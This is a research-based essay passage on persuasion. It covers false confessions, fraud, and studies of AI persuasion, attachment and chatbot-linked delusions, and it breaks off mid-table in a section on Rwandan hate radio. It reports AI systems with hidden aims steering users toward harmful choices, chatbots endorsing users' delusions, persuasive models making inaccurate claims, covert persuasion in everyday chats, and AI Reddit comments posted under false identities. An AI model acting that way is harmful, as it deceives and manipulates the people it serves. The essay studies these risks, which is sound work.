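Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence in 1996. They asked 75 students to type letters that a partner read aloud, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, but 69% signed a confession. Later, 28% told someone else they had done it, apparently believing it, and 9% invented details of how it happened. When students had to type fast and the partner claimed to have seen them press the key, everyone signed and 65% seemed to believe they had done it.

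Critics pointed out that anyone can hit a wrong key without noticing, and that admitting it had few consequences for the students. A murder suspect knows much more about what he did and has far more to lose. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a more serious version, in which they told students over three interviews that their parents had described a crime they had committed as teenagers, and encouraged them to picture it. Of the 30 students told this, 21 appeared to develop false memories of the crime.

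Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek objected in 2018 that Shaw and Porter had counted people as remembering the event when they had only accepted that it happened and speculated about it. Under a stricter definition, fewer than a third had false memories. The rest of the original 70% still matter, because Reilly did not need a vivid memory to sign his confession. But neither experiment can show how often real suspects come to believe they are guilty.

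### How long frauds build trust

Fraudsters cannot confine their victims, so they have to build dependence through a relationship. Long-running investment and romance frauds usually begin with an apparently accidental message or a meeting on a dating site. The fraudster then gives the victim attention, often every day, for weeks or months before asking for anything. The fraudster also moves the conversation somewhere private and may encourage the victim to keep the relationship secret from family and friends.

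The fraudster brings up money later. In a romance fraud, they may ask for help with an emergency. In an investment fraud, they mention doing well from trading and offer to help the victim start. The victim puts in a small sum, sees a profit on a convincing website and may even be able to withdraw some of it, then deposits more. When the victim tries to take out a large amount, the fraudster invents a tax or fee that they must pay first. Paying it can seem sensible to someone who would otherwise have to accept that the savings and the relationship are gone.

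A fraudster who hopes for a bigger deposit will let an investor withdraw money early, just as a genuine company would, so the payment is very weak evidence that the investment is real. The early withdrawal exploits people's epistemic vigilance because it looks like a test that the investment has passed.

Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, and confidence and romance fraud for $929 million. Older people reported $3.5 billion in investment fraud losses in nearly 17,000 complaints, or about $200,000 each, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. A few very large losses raise that average, so the typical victim lost less. These figures cover only reported crimes, and Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* notes that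 many victims never come forward.

Most people who receive a fraudulent message lose nothing. *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* counts about 453,000 complaints of online fraud in 2025, or roughly one for every 600 American adults. Fraud can still ruin its victims. Suppose a gang messages 100,000 people and ten of them lose $60,000 each, close to the average in the cryptocurrency complaints that FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) describes. The average loss across everyone contacted is only $6.

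Some fraudsters may accept a low success rate on purpose. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that some tell implausible stories so that sceptical people will ignore them, which leaves more time for the few who reply. AI weakens this reason for being selective, because fraudsters can use it to keep talking to doubters as well with little effort.

### AI advisers with a hidden aim

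Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when people get advice from an AI that isn't on their side. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again.

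One group of participants talked to a neutral assistant. A second group talked to one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option, such as a product that might not exist or a habit of blaming oneself. A third group's assistant had the same aim and was also given a list of known manipulation tactics. All three assistants were versions of GPT-4o and received the results of the participant's personality test.

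| Odds of rating the hidden option above the best one, compared with the neutral assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a hidden aim | 5.2 times | 5.5 times |
| Assistant with a hidden aim and a list of tactics | 8.0 times | 5.7 times |

These effects are large, though expressing them as odds can make them look larger than they are. If 10% of people had preferred the hidden option after talking to the neutral assistant, 5.2 times the odds would mean that about 37% preferred it after talking to the manipulative one. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall, so a company or criminal may not need expertise in psychology to get a model to manipulate people.

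Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Participants had no money at stake, the products had no brand names and the problems belonged to an imaginary user, so people had little reason to defend their first choice. They also could not check the AI's claims with a friend or a search engine, as they might before a real purchase. The experiment shows that people can miss a hidden aim in a short conversation, but it did not measure how many would have bought the product.

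### Attachment to companion-like AI

People may be more easily influenced by an adviser they have grown fond of. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how such attachment to AI develops. In this study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

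| Measure (0 to 100 scale) | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +5 |

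A month of conversations with a warm AI did not detectably improve people's emotional health or reduce their loneliness. People enjoyed the warm AI less over time but became sadder about losing it. They found very warm versions less appealing than moderately warm ones.

The belief changes that Kirk and colleagues report were about AI itself, and it isn't clear that attachment caused them. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's warmth rather than participants' attachment to it, and an AI that talks about its feelings is suggesting that it has some. Participants may simply have believed it. The trial doesn't show whether an attached user would also accept an AI's views on money, medicine or politics. One conversation had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

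People reacted very differently, which the averages hid. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Warmth doesn't explain most of these cases, because many people who talked to cold versions showed the same pattern. Warmth added about one case for every 23 people. Warmth combined with personal and emotional conversation added about one for every 11, compared with discussing politics with a cold version.

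These patterns are not diagnoses. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence to call them true attachment or behavioural addiction. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which heavy users tended to be lonelier, but lonely people may also use chatbots more.

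### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. Since 2025, news reports have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The reports often call this "AI psychosis". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the term "AI delusions" instead, because psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disordered thought.

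*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group. About half came from the users themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Many people became isolated or lost relationships, 31 lost jobs, and four accounts described a death by suicide. Only 11 accounts mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but relatives may not have known about one.

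These accounts give good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common such delusions are. The support group had asked for accounts of harm, so people who used chatbots without trouble had no reason to write in. Nobody could verify the stories, and two clinicians reading the same account disagreed 29% of the time about whether it described delusions. The accounts also cannot show that chatbots caused the illness, since someone who is already becoming unwell may start talking to a chatbot all night. Morrin and colleagues make both points themselves.

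The nearest thing to a rate comes from OpenAI. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), the company estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This figure doesn't show whether chatbots cause no new illness or a great deal of it, because many users would be ill anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 345 has schizophrenia, and at that rate a group of 800 million would include more than two million people with that condition alone.

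Chatbots could plausibly make delusions worse by agreeing with them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found initial evidence that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. For example, a user suggests that he has made a great discovery, the chatbot agrees, and he returns with a bolder claim. He may take the agreement as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats his own. Many healthy people have odd ideas, and how serious a delusion is depends partly on how strongly someone believes it and how much they think about it. Long conversations with an agreeable chatbot could increase both.

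Ordinary experiments would probably miss harm of this kind. Suppose regular conversations with a chatbot triggered a delusion in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of finding no cases, and a single case would barely change the average result. Researchers also often exclude the people most at risk, as Sabour and colleagues did when they turned away anyone with a current mental illness. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by early 2026, so at the same rate about 90,000 of them would develop delusions.

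## Persuasion by AI in conversation and in everyday use

When researchers pay people to discuss politics with an AI, a single conversation changes their opinions more than a campaign advertisement or a typed conversation with an expert human persuader. The AI's main advantage seems to be producing relevant claims, true or false, much faster than a person can. Conversations like these are rare in everyday use. When a chatbot slipped political arguments into ordinary chats for eight weeks, its users' opinions hardly changed.

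### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists used to think that people believed conspiracy theories because the theories met a need, such as a sense of control, and that evidence would therefore have little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested that believers had never heard good enough evidence. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

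The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read the explanation and argued against the theory in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated. Among people who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. In the original analysis of the first experiment, 27% of them ended up thinking the theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about six points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

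Some of these details may change. *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article after the researchers reported that they had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months.

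AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories even if they do not trust AI. In a later experiment described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the arguments also reduced belief among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have since had success countering conspiracy theories that are still emerging. However, Costello and colleagues have shown that AI can argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them.

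### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested which features of a chatbot most affect how persuasive it is. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after.

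A conversation with an AI model moved people by 9.4 points on average and was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

| What the researchers varied | Difference in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.6 points |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, alike in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
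| Training for persuasion, open-source models | +2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The most successful method of training a chatbot to persuade used a second model to choose its replies. Researchers trained this second model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign or criminal group with little money could therefore build an effective persuader that lacks the safeguards of a large company's model. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations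 made no clear difference to its persuasiveness.

Tailoring an AI's message to each person has made it only slightly more persuasive in tests, although many people have feared this kind of persuasion. In the largest of these tests, the model received details such as the person's age, gender, party and reasons for their view, but no method of personalisation added as much as one point. This may be partly because every chatbot in the study could already read and answer what the person wrote. Earlier work on single messages had also found small gains. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, when an AI-written message matched people's ideology, they were willing to give a politician about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation's difference in how liberal they were.

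Information mattered much more. The researchers compared several persuasion techniques with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the techniques, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This does not prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, because instructions that produce more claims may also change the argument in other ways.

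The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Automated checks rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every feature chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since explicitly telling one model to invent information produced more false claims but no more persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of true ones.

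### Conversations about elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Before three national elections, Hause Lin, Rand and others ran experiments in which a chatbot argued for one of the main candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

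These differences fit the research on election campaigns, which found that information persuades people more when they know little about its subject. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years and about Harris for much less time. But the countries also differed in their parties and participants, so this explanation is only a guess. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the researchers also found effects of more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The evidence that human campaigners persuade people is also clearest for ballot measures.

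About a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts.

Someone can feel slightly warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the other one, so a shift of four points on a rating scale does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That could have made them more resistant, or more willing to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

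### AI against expert persuaders

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against progressively better human persuaders. Participants exchanged messages with either a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, about one of ten British policy questions.

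The human persuaders had strong reasons to try, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The researchers held a three-week tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and were paid for about eight hours of research on them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
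|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours being coached with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their improvement of one point could have been due to chance. After allowing for chance, the researchers found nobody among the 275 ordinary people, tournament winners and debaters who was more persuasive than AI.

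The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Under the new limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world. The estimated difference was zero, with a plausible range of less than two points either way.

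This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI won through subtle psychological skill, because it could still have used that skill in short messages. But the restriction changed both speed and length, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by about half as much.

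People could not tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In terms of epistemic vigilance, people checked how much argument they received, but few had time to check whether it was true.

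### Asking for money

People can report a change of opinion without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some exchanged messages with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what a small donation could achieve.

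People who talked to the AI donated 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to a canvasser donated 7 pence more. The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type, and much of their experience came from speaking to people. The money was also easy to give away, since it was a bonus that the participants had only just received. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

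Most of the changes in political opinion had also disappeared. When the researchers questioned people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to come only from people saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But by then the AI was only 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, so a campaign that used it once, long before an election, would gain little.

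### AI against campaign videos

Advertising is a more practical comparison than 15-minute conversations with debating champions, which campaigns rarely use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, AI models increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models moved people's views by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for a video in an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the participants.

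An earlier study by the same three researchers and others had found no clear difference between a chatbot and a video. Newer models may be more persuasive, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but the chatbots also had far more time than the video and typically wrote more than 600 words. A fair test of efficiency would give the video equal time, although few voters would watch for that long.

The second experiment complicates the finding that information makes AI persuasive. The researchers told four newer models either simply to persuade or to use information, the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

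| Model | Effect with plain instruction | Effect with instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the gains were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. It nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. That drop is more convincing, because the same instruction had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment.

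Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by using AI to rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. People were persuaded most when the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition. GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Named sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while openly rebutting the person was associated with less persuasion. These are only correlations. A chatbot might suggest signing a petition because the person already seems to agree, and might argue back because they don't.

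Both research groups' findings can be right. Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many claims a chatbot made, and many of those claims would not include a source or a number. But telling a model to use more information is evidently not a reliable way to make it persuasive.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot service to see what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in three American states and paid them to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

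In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely enough to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

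The chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the people it was supposed to persuade, and in only 3.4% of their conversations. After five weeks it had reached just a third of them, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen.

Missed exposure explains only part of the weak result. Dividing by the share reached gives the effect on people who received the message:

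0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues use a stricter measure, the increase in the share of people who heard the chatbot argue for its assigned side at least once. That increase was 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of about 0.07. By either measure, people who received the covert message moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation.

The covert messages were also brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. The effect of the covert arguments had probably also faded, since people might have heard them weeks before the survey, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument within the last day, the estimated effect of hearing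 it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This evidence is weaker because those people were not a random group.

The third of users whose earlier chats had suggested the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many of these brief persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. But even they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of daily repetition.

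A separate test suggests that the topic mattered more than the chatbot's skill. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had similarly instructed to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

Users also seemed to notice the covert persuasion. They were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

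The experiment may overstate or understate what a company could do. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up in talk about jobs and money, so a company would probably have more trouble persuading people about abortion or immigration. Abortion appeared in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. But the researchers used only written instructions, while a company could train its model to persuade and could slant answers on many subjects for years.

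### AI comments on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit seemed to find much larger effects. It took place in r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion, invite others to dispute it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for several months without telling anyone. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

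According to a draft of the results, the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. For some comments, a second AI guessed the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, but these personalised comments did little better than the general ones. The researchers decided not to publish after users, moderators and Reddit objected.

The comparison with human comments favours the AI, which tried to change the poster's mind every time, while many people comment on the forum to joke, agree or add a detail. A delta shows only that someone said their view had changed, at least in part. The experiment does show that AI can persuade people who don't know they are dealing with it, and that a false identity is easy to maintain in writing. It cannot show how well honest arguments would have done, because many of the comments relied on invented life stories.

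### How much this matters outside experiments

Researchers mostly agree that AI can persuade people who talk to it about politics, but they disagree about how often that will happen. Simon thinks attention is harder to win than agreement and expects this to keep the effects modest. Rand also considers getting people to engage "a high bar to clear". According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

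The advertising experiment by Chen, Kalla and others gives a rough idea of what a campaign could expect. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 talked to the chatbot. If the chatbot changed the minds of 20% of those 73, it would win over about 15 people, or one in 550 who saw the advertisement. That is not much better than the best estimate for ordinary campaign contact late in a general election, one in 800, and much of the effect would fade before voting day.

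Those who are more worried point to scale. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations in the week before an election and 0.5% are about voting, that is 500,000 conversations, many of them with people who have asked for its opinion. No campaign has to pay to attract these people. Velez and colleagues reply that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be an exception.

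The greatest worry is about the companies that run the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, its makers could still decide which positions it would argue for. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed almost immediately, which supports the view that crude attempts will fail. A slight slant in answers to political questions would be harder for any one user to notice, although outside researchers could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly.

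On the present evidence, the sceptics are right about covert persuasion through today's general-purpose chatbots, and the effects of open persuasion depend mainly on whether people choose to talk to the AI. That could change, because campaigns already use AI to text voters, and people who get used to asking AI about their health and money may start asking it about politics. Opposing campaigns would partly cancel each other out, as they do with advertising, but only if both sides have access to similar models.

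### Whether human minds have hidden flaws

Some people fear that the mind may have undiscovered weaknesses, like bugs in software. They worry that a company that records what billions of people do could find these weaknesses by trial and error and use them to control beliefs, even if no one understood why this worked.

Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, a weakness that psychologists discovered only in the 1970s. Social media companies have used records of behaviour to learn what keeps people scrolling, often without a theory of why it works. But attention is easier to measure than changes in belief, and a person can watch videos for hours without adopting the opinions in them.

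The persuasion experiments had several chances to reveal a powerful flaw that most people share, but they found no clear sign of one. The trial-and-error training used by Hackenburg and colleagues could have favoured any kind of reply that worked, however odd. It made open-source models about two points more persuasive, while also leading them to make more factual claims, and commercial models less than one point more persuasive. Using personal details added less than half a point. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed, it could only match skilled debaters, though a secret technique should still have worked at that speed. The AI's lead over humans was about 3 to 9 points in the subgroups where it was statistically clear, so no large group stood out as defenceless.

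Data on people's real behaviour have so far helped advertisers sell products, but not control people. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported showing advertisements for beauty products to about three million Facebook users, whose personalities they had inferred from pages the users had "liked". Purchases were about 50% higher when the advertisement matched how outgoing the user was, but only 390 people, roughly one in 8,000, bought anything. Critics said that Facebook's system had helped to decide who saw each version, so the groups may not have been comparable.

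None of this rules out flaws that affect very few people. Suppose a message raises the share of people who do something from 1% to 1.1%. To detect that increase reliably, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as took part in the largest AI persuasion study. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test in a day and wouldn't have to publish the result. Its records would also cover years of each person's life, whereas the experiments used a short questionnaire and a few minutes of text.

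One version of the hidden-flaws claim is that some trick would let AI change most people's beliefs at will through text. The experiments are evidence against this, because large searches for more persuasive methods mainly led to AI giving more arguments. They provide little evidence about the other version, which involves rare weaknesses or methods that take months. The nearest known example of that version may be the delusions that some people have developed during long conversations with chatbots, in which the chatbot often did no more than agree.

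## Harm to people who took no part in the exchange

A message cannot change the beliefs of someone it never reaches, either directly or through other people, but it can affect people outside its original audience in three ways. Recipients may pass it on. People it persuades may attack others or vote against others' interests. And some people do harm because they expect a message to influence others, even if it influences nobody.

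### The two-step flow

During the 1940 US presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, to find out how newspapers and radio affected their choices. Voters mentioned political conversations more often than newspapers or radio. The researchers suggested that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", the people others turn to for advice, and from them to everyone else. This theory became known as the two-step flow.

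Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women who had influenced their recent decisions about groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, then tracked down some of the people they named. Opinion leaders turned up in every social class. They usually followed the media more closely than the people they advised did, and friends often consulted one woman about clothes and a different one about politics.

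If the theory is right, a message can influence many people who never saw it, but only if opinion leaders accept it first. But the Decatur study did not show that most influence works this way. The sociologist Todd Gitlin later pointed out that more than half of the women's changes of opinion about public affairs had involved no personal contact they could remember.

### Project Revere

By the early 1950s the US Air Force had dropped more than two billion leaflets but knew little about what happened to the messages afterwards. Between 1951 and 1953 it paid about $300,000 to a University of Washington team, led by the sociologist Stuart Dodd, to find out. Friedman's *Project Revere* describes how aircraft dropped roughly 750,000 leaflets on some 30 American towns. Many of the leaflets warned that an enemy bomber could cut off radios, telephones and newspapers, and asked people to post back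 a card and give spare copies to others. Interviewers then asked residents what they knew.

The more leaflets the aircraft dropped, the more people learned the message, but with rapidly diminishing returns:

| Leaflets dropped per resident | Residents who learned the message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 16 | 55% |

In a test in eight small towns, dropping 32 leaflets per resident did little better than dropping 16. Only about half of the residents picked up a leaflet, however many were dropped, and only about 6% heard the message from someone else. People who had only heard about a leaflet were half as likely to talk about it as people who had found one, so the message tended to die out as it spread.

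Another of the project's reports concluded instead that more people would hear about a leaflet in conversation than would see it. The reports may have drawn on different tests, and how far the news spread probably depended largely on whether people had a reason to talk. One test gave them a strong reason by asking them to "Help Paul Revere", the American revolutionary who rode through the night to warn of a British attack. People typically passed on one of these handbills ten minutes after getting it. The researchers calculated that one person with three handbills could reach 2,000 people within two hours at that rate. But nearly everyone would have to cooperate and keep finding people who had not yet heard, which would soon become impossible in a small town.

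News of the leaflets spread quickly and then stopped. Of the people who ever learned a message, about half did so within three hours and about 80% by the end of the first day.

The messages also changed as people repeated them. In some cases only 1% of the original remained after five people had passed it on, as would happen if each person kept about 40% of what they had heard. Someone at the end of the chain has no leaflet to check the story against, and may act on something the sender never wrote.

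These were peaceful towns where people had nothing to fear from discussing a leaflet. In wartime, people may have more urgent reasons to pass on a warning but may also be punished for doing so.

### Whether propaganda works through go-betweens

A short essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argues that the main purpose of propaganda is to create "human conduits", who adopt a message and repeat it to their friends (trevor, 2023, *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*). On this view, it is a mistake to picture each listener as a point won or lost.

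The essay gives two reasons this would be effective. People trust a friend more than a poster or a broadcaster, and a clever friend will adapt the argument to suit the listener. Some go-betweens are also far more useful than others, and an idea attracts better speakers and writers as it becomes popular. In future, trevor suggests, AI might search social media for the people best able to spread a particular message.

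The first reason fits what psychologists know about epistemic vigilance. People check whether a source means them well, and they usually think their friends do. But friends also filter out a lot. The Beijing students who gained access to foreign news passed on little of it to their roommates, and people in the conspiracy experiments were more reluctant to post a false theory than to believe it. trevor offers no measurements, so the essay can't show that go-betweens matter more than direct persuasion, though there is evidence that they sometimes do, the best of which comes from a genocide.

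### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, extremists from the country's Hutu majority seized power and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsi had died by late July. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by Hutu extremists, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged its listeners to exterminate them. Even Tutsi who had never heard the broadcasts were in danger from those listeners.

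*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence the station caused. Like the studies of radio in Nazi Germany and central Africa, it uses differences in reception caused by hills. It measures violence by the number of people prosecuted for it in each village. Participation was 12% to 13% higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation greater. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference.

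He also found that broadcasts affected villages next to the ones that received them. More people in a village took part in militia violence when more people in the surrounding villages could hear RTLM, even after he allowed for the village's own reception. His estimates imply these totals:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Due to reception in the same village | Due to reception in nearby villages |
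|---|---|---|---|
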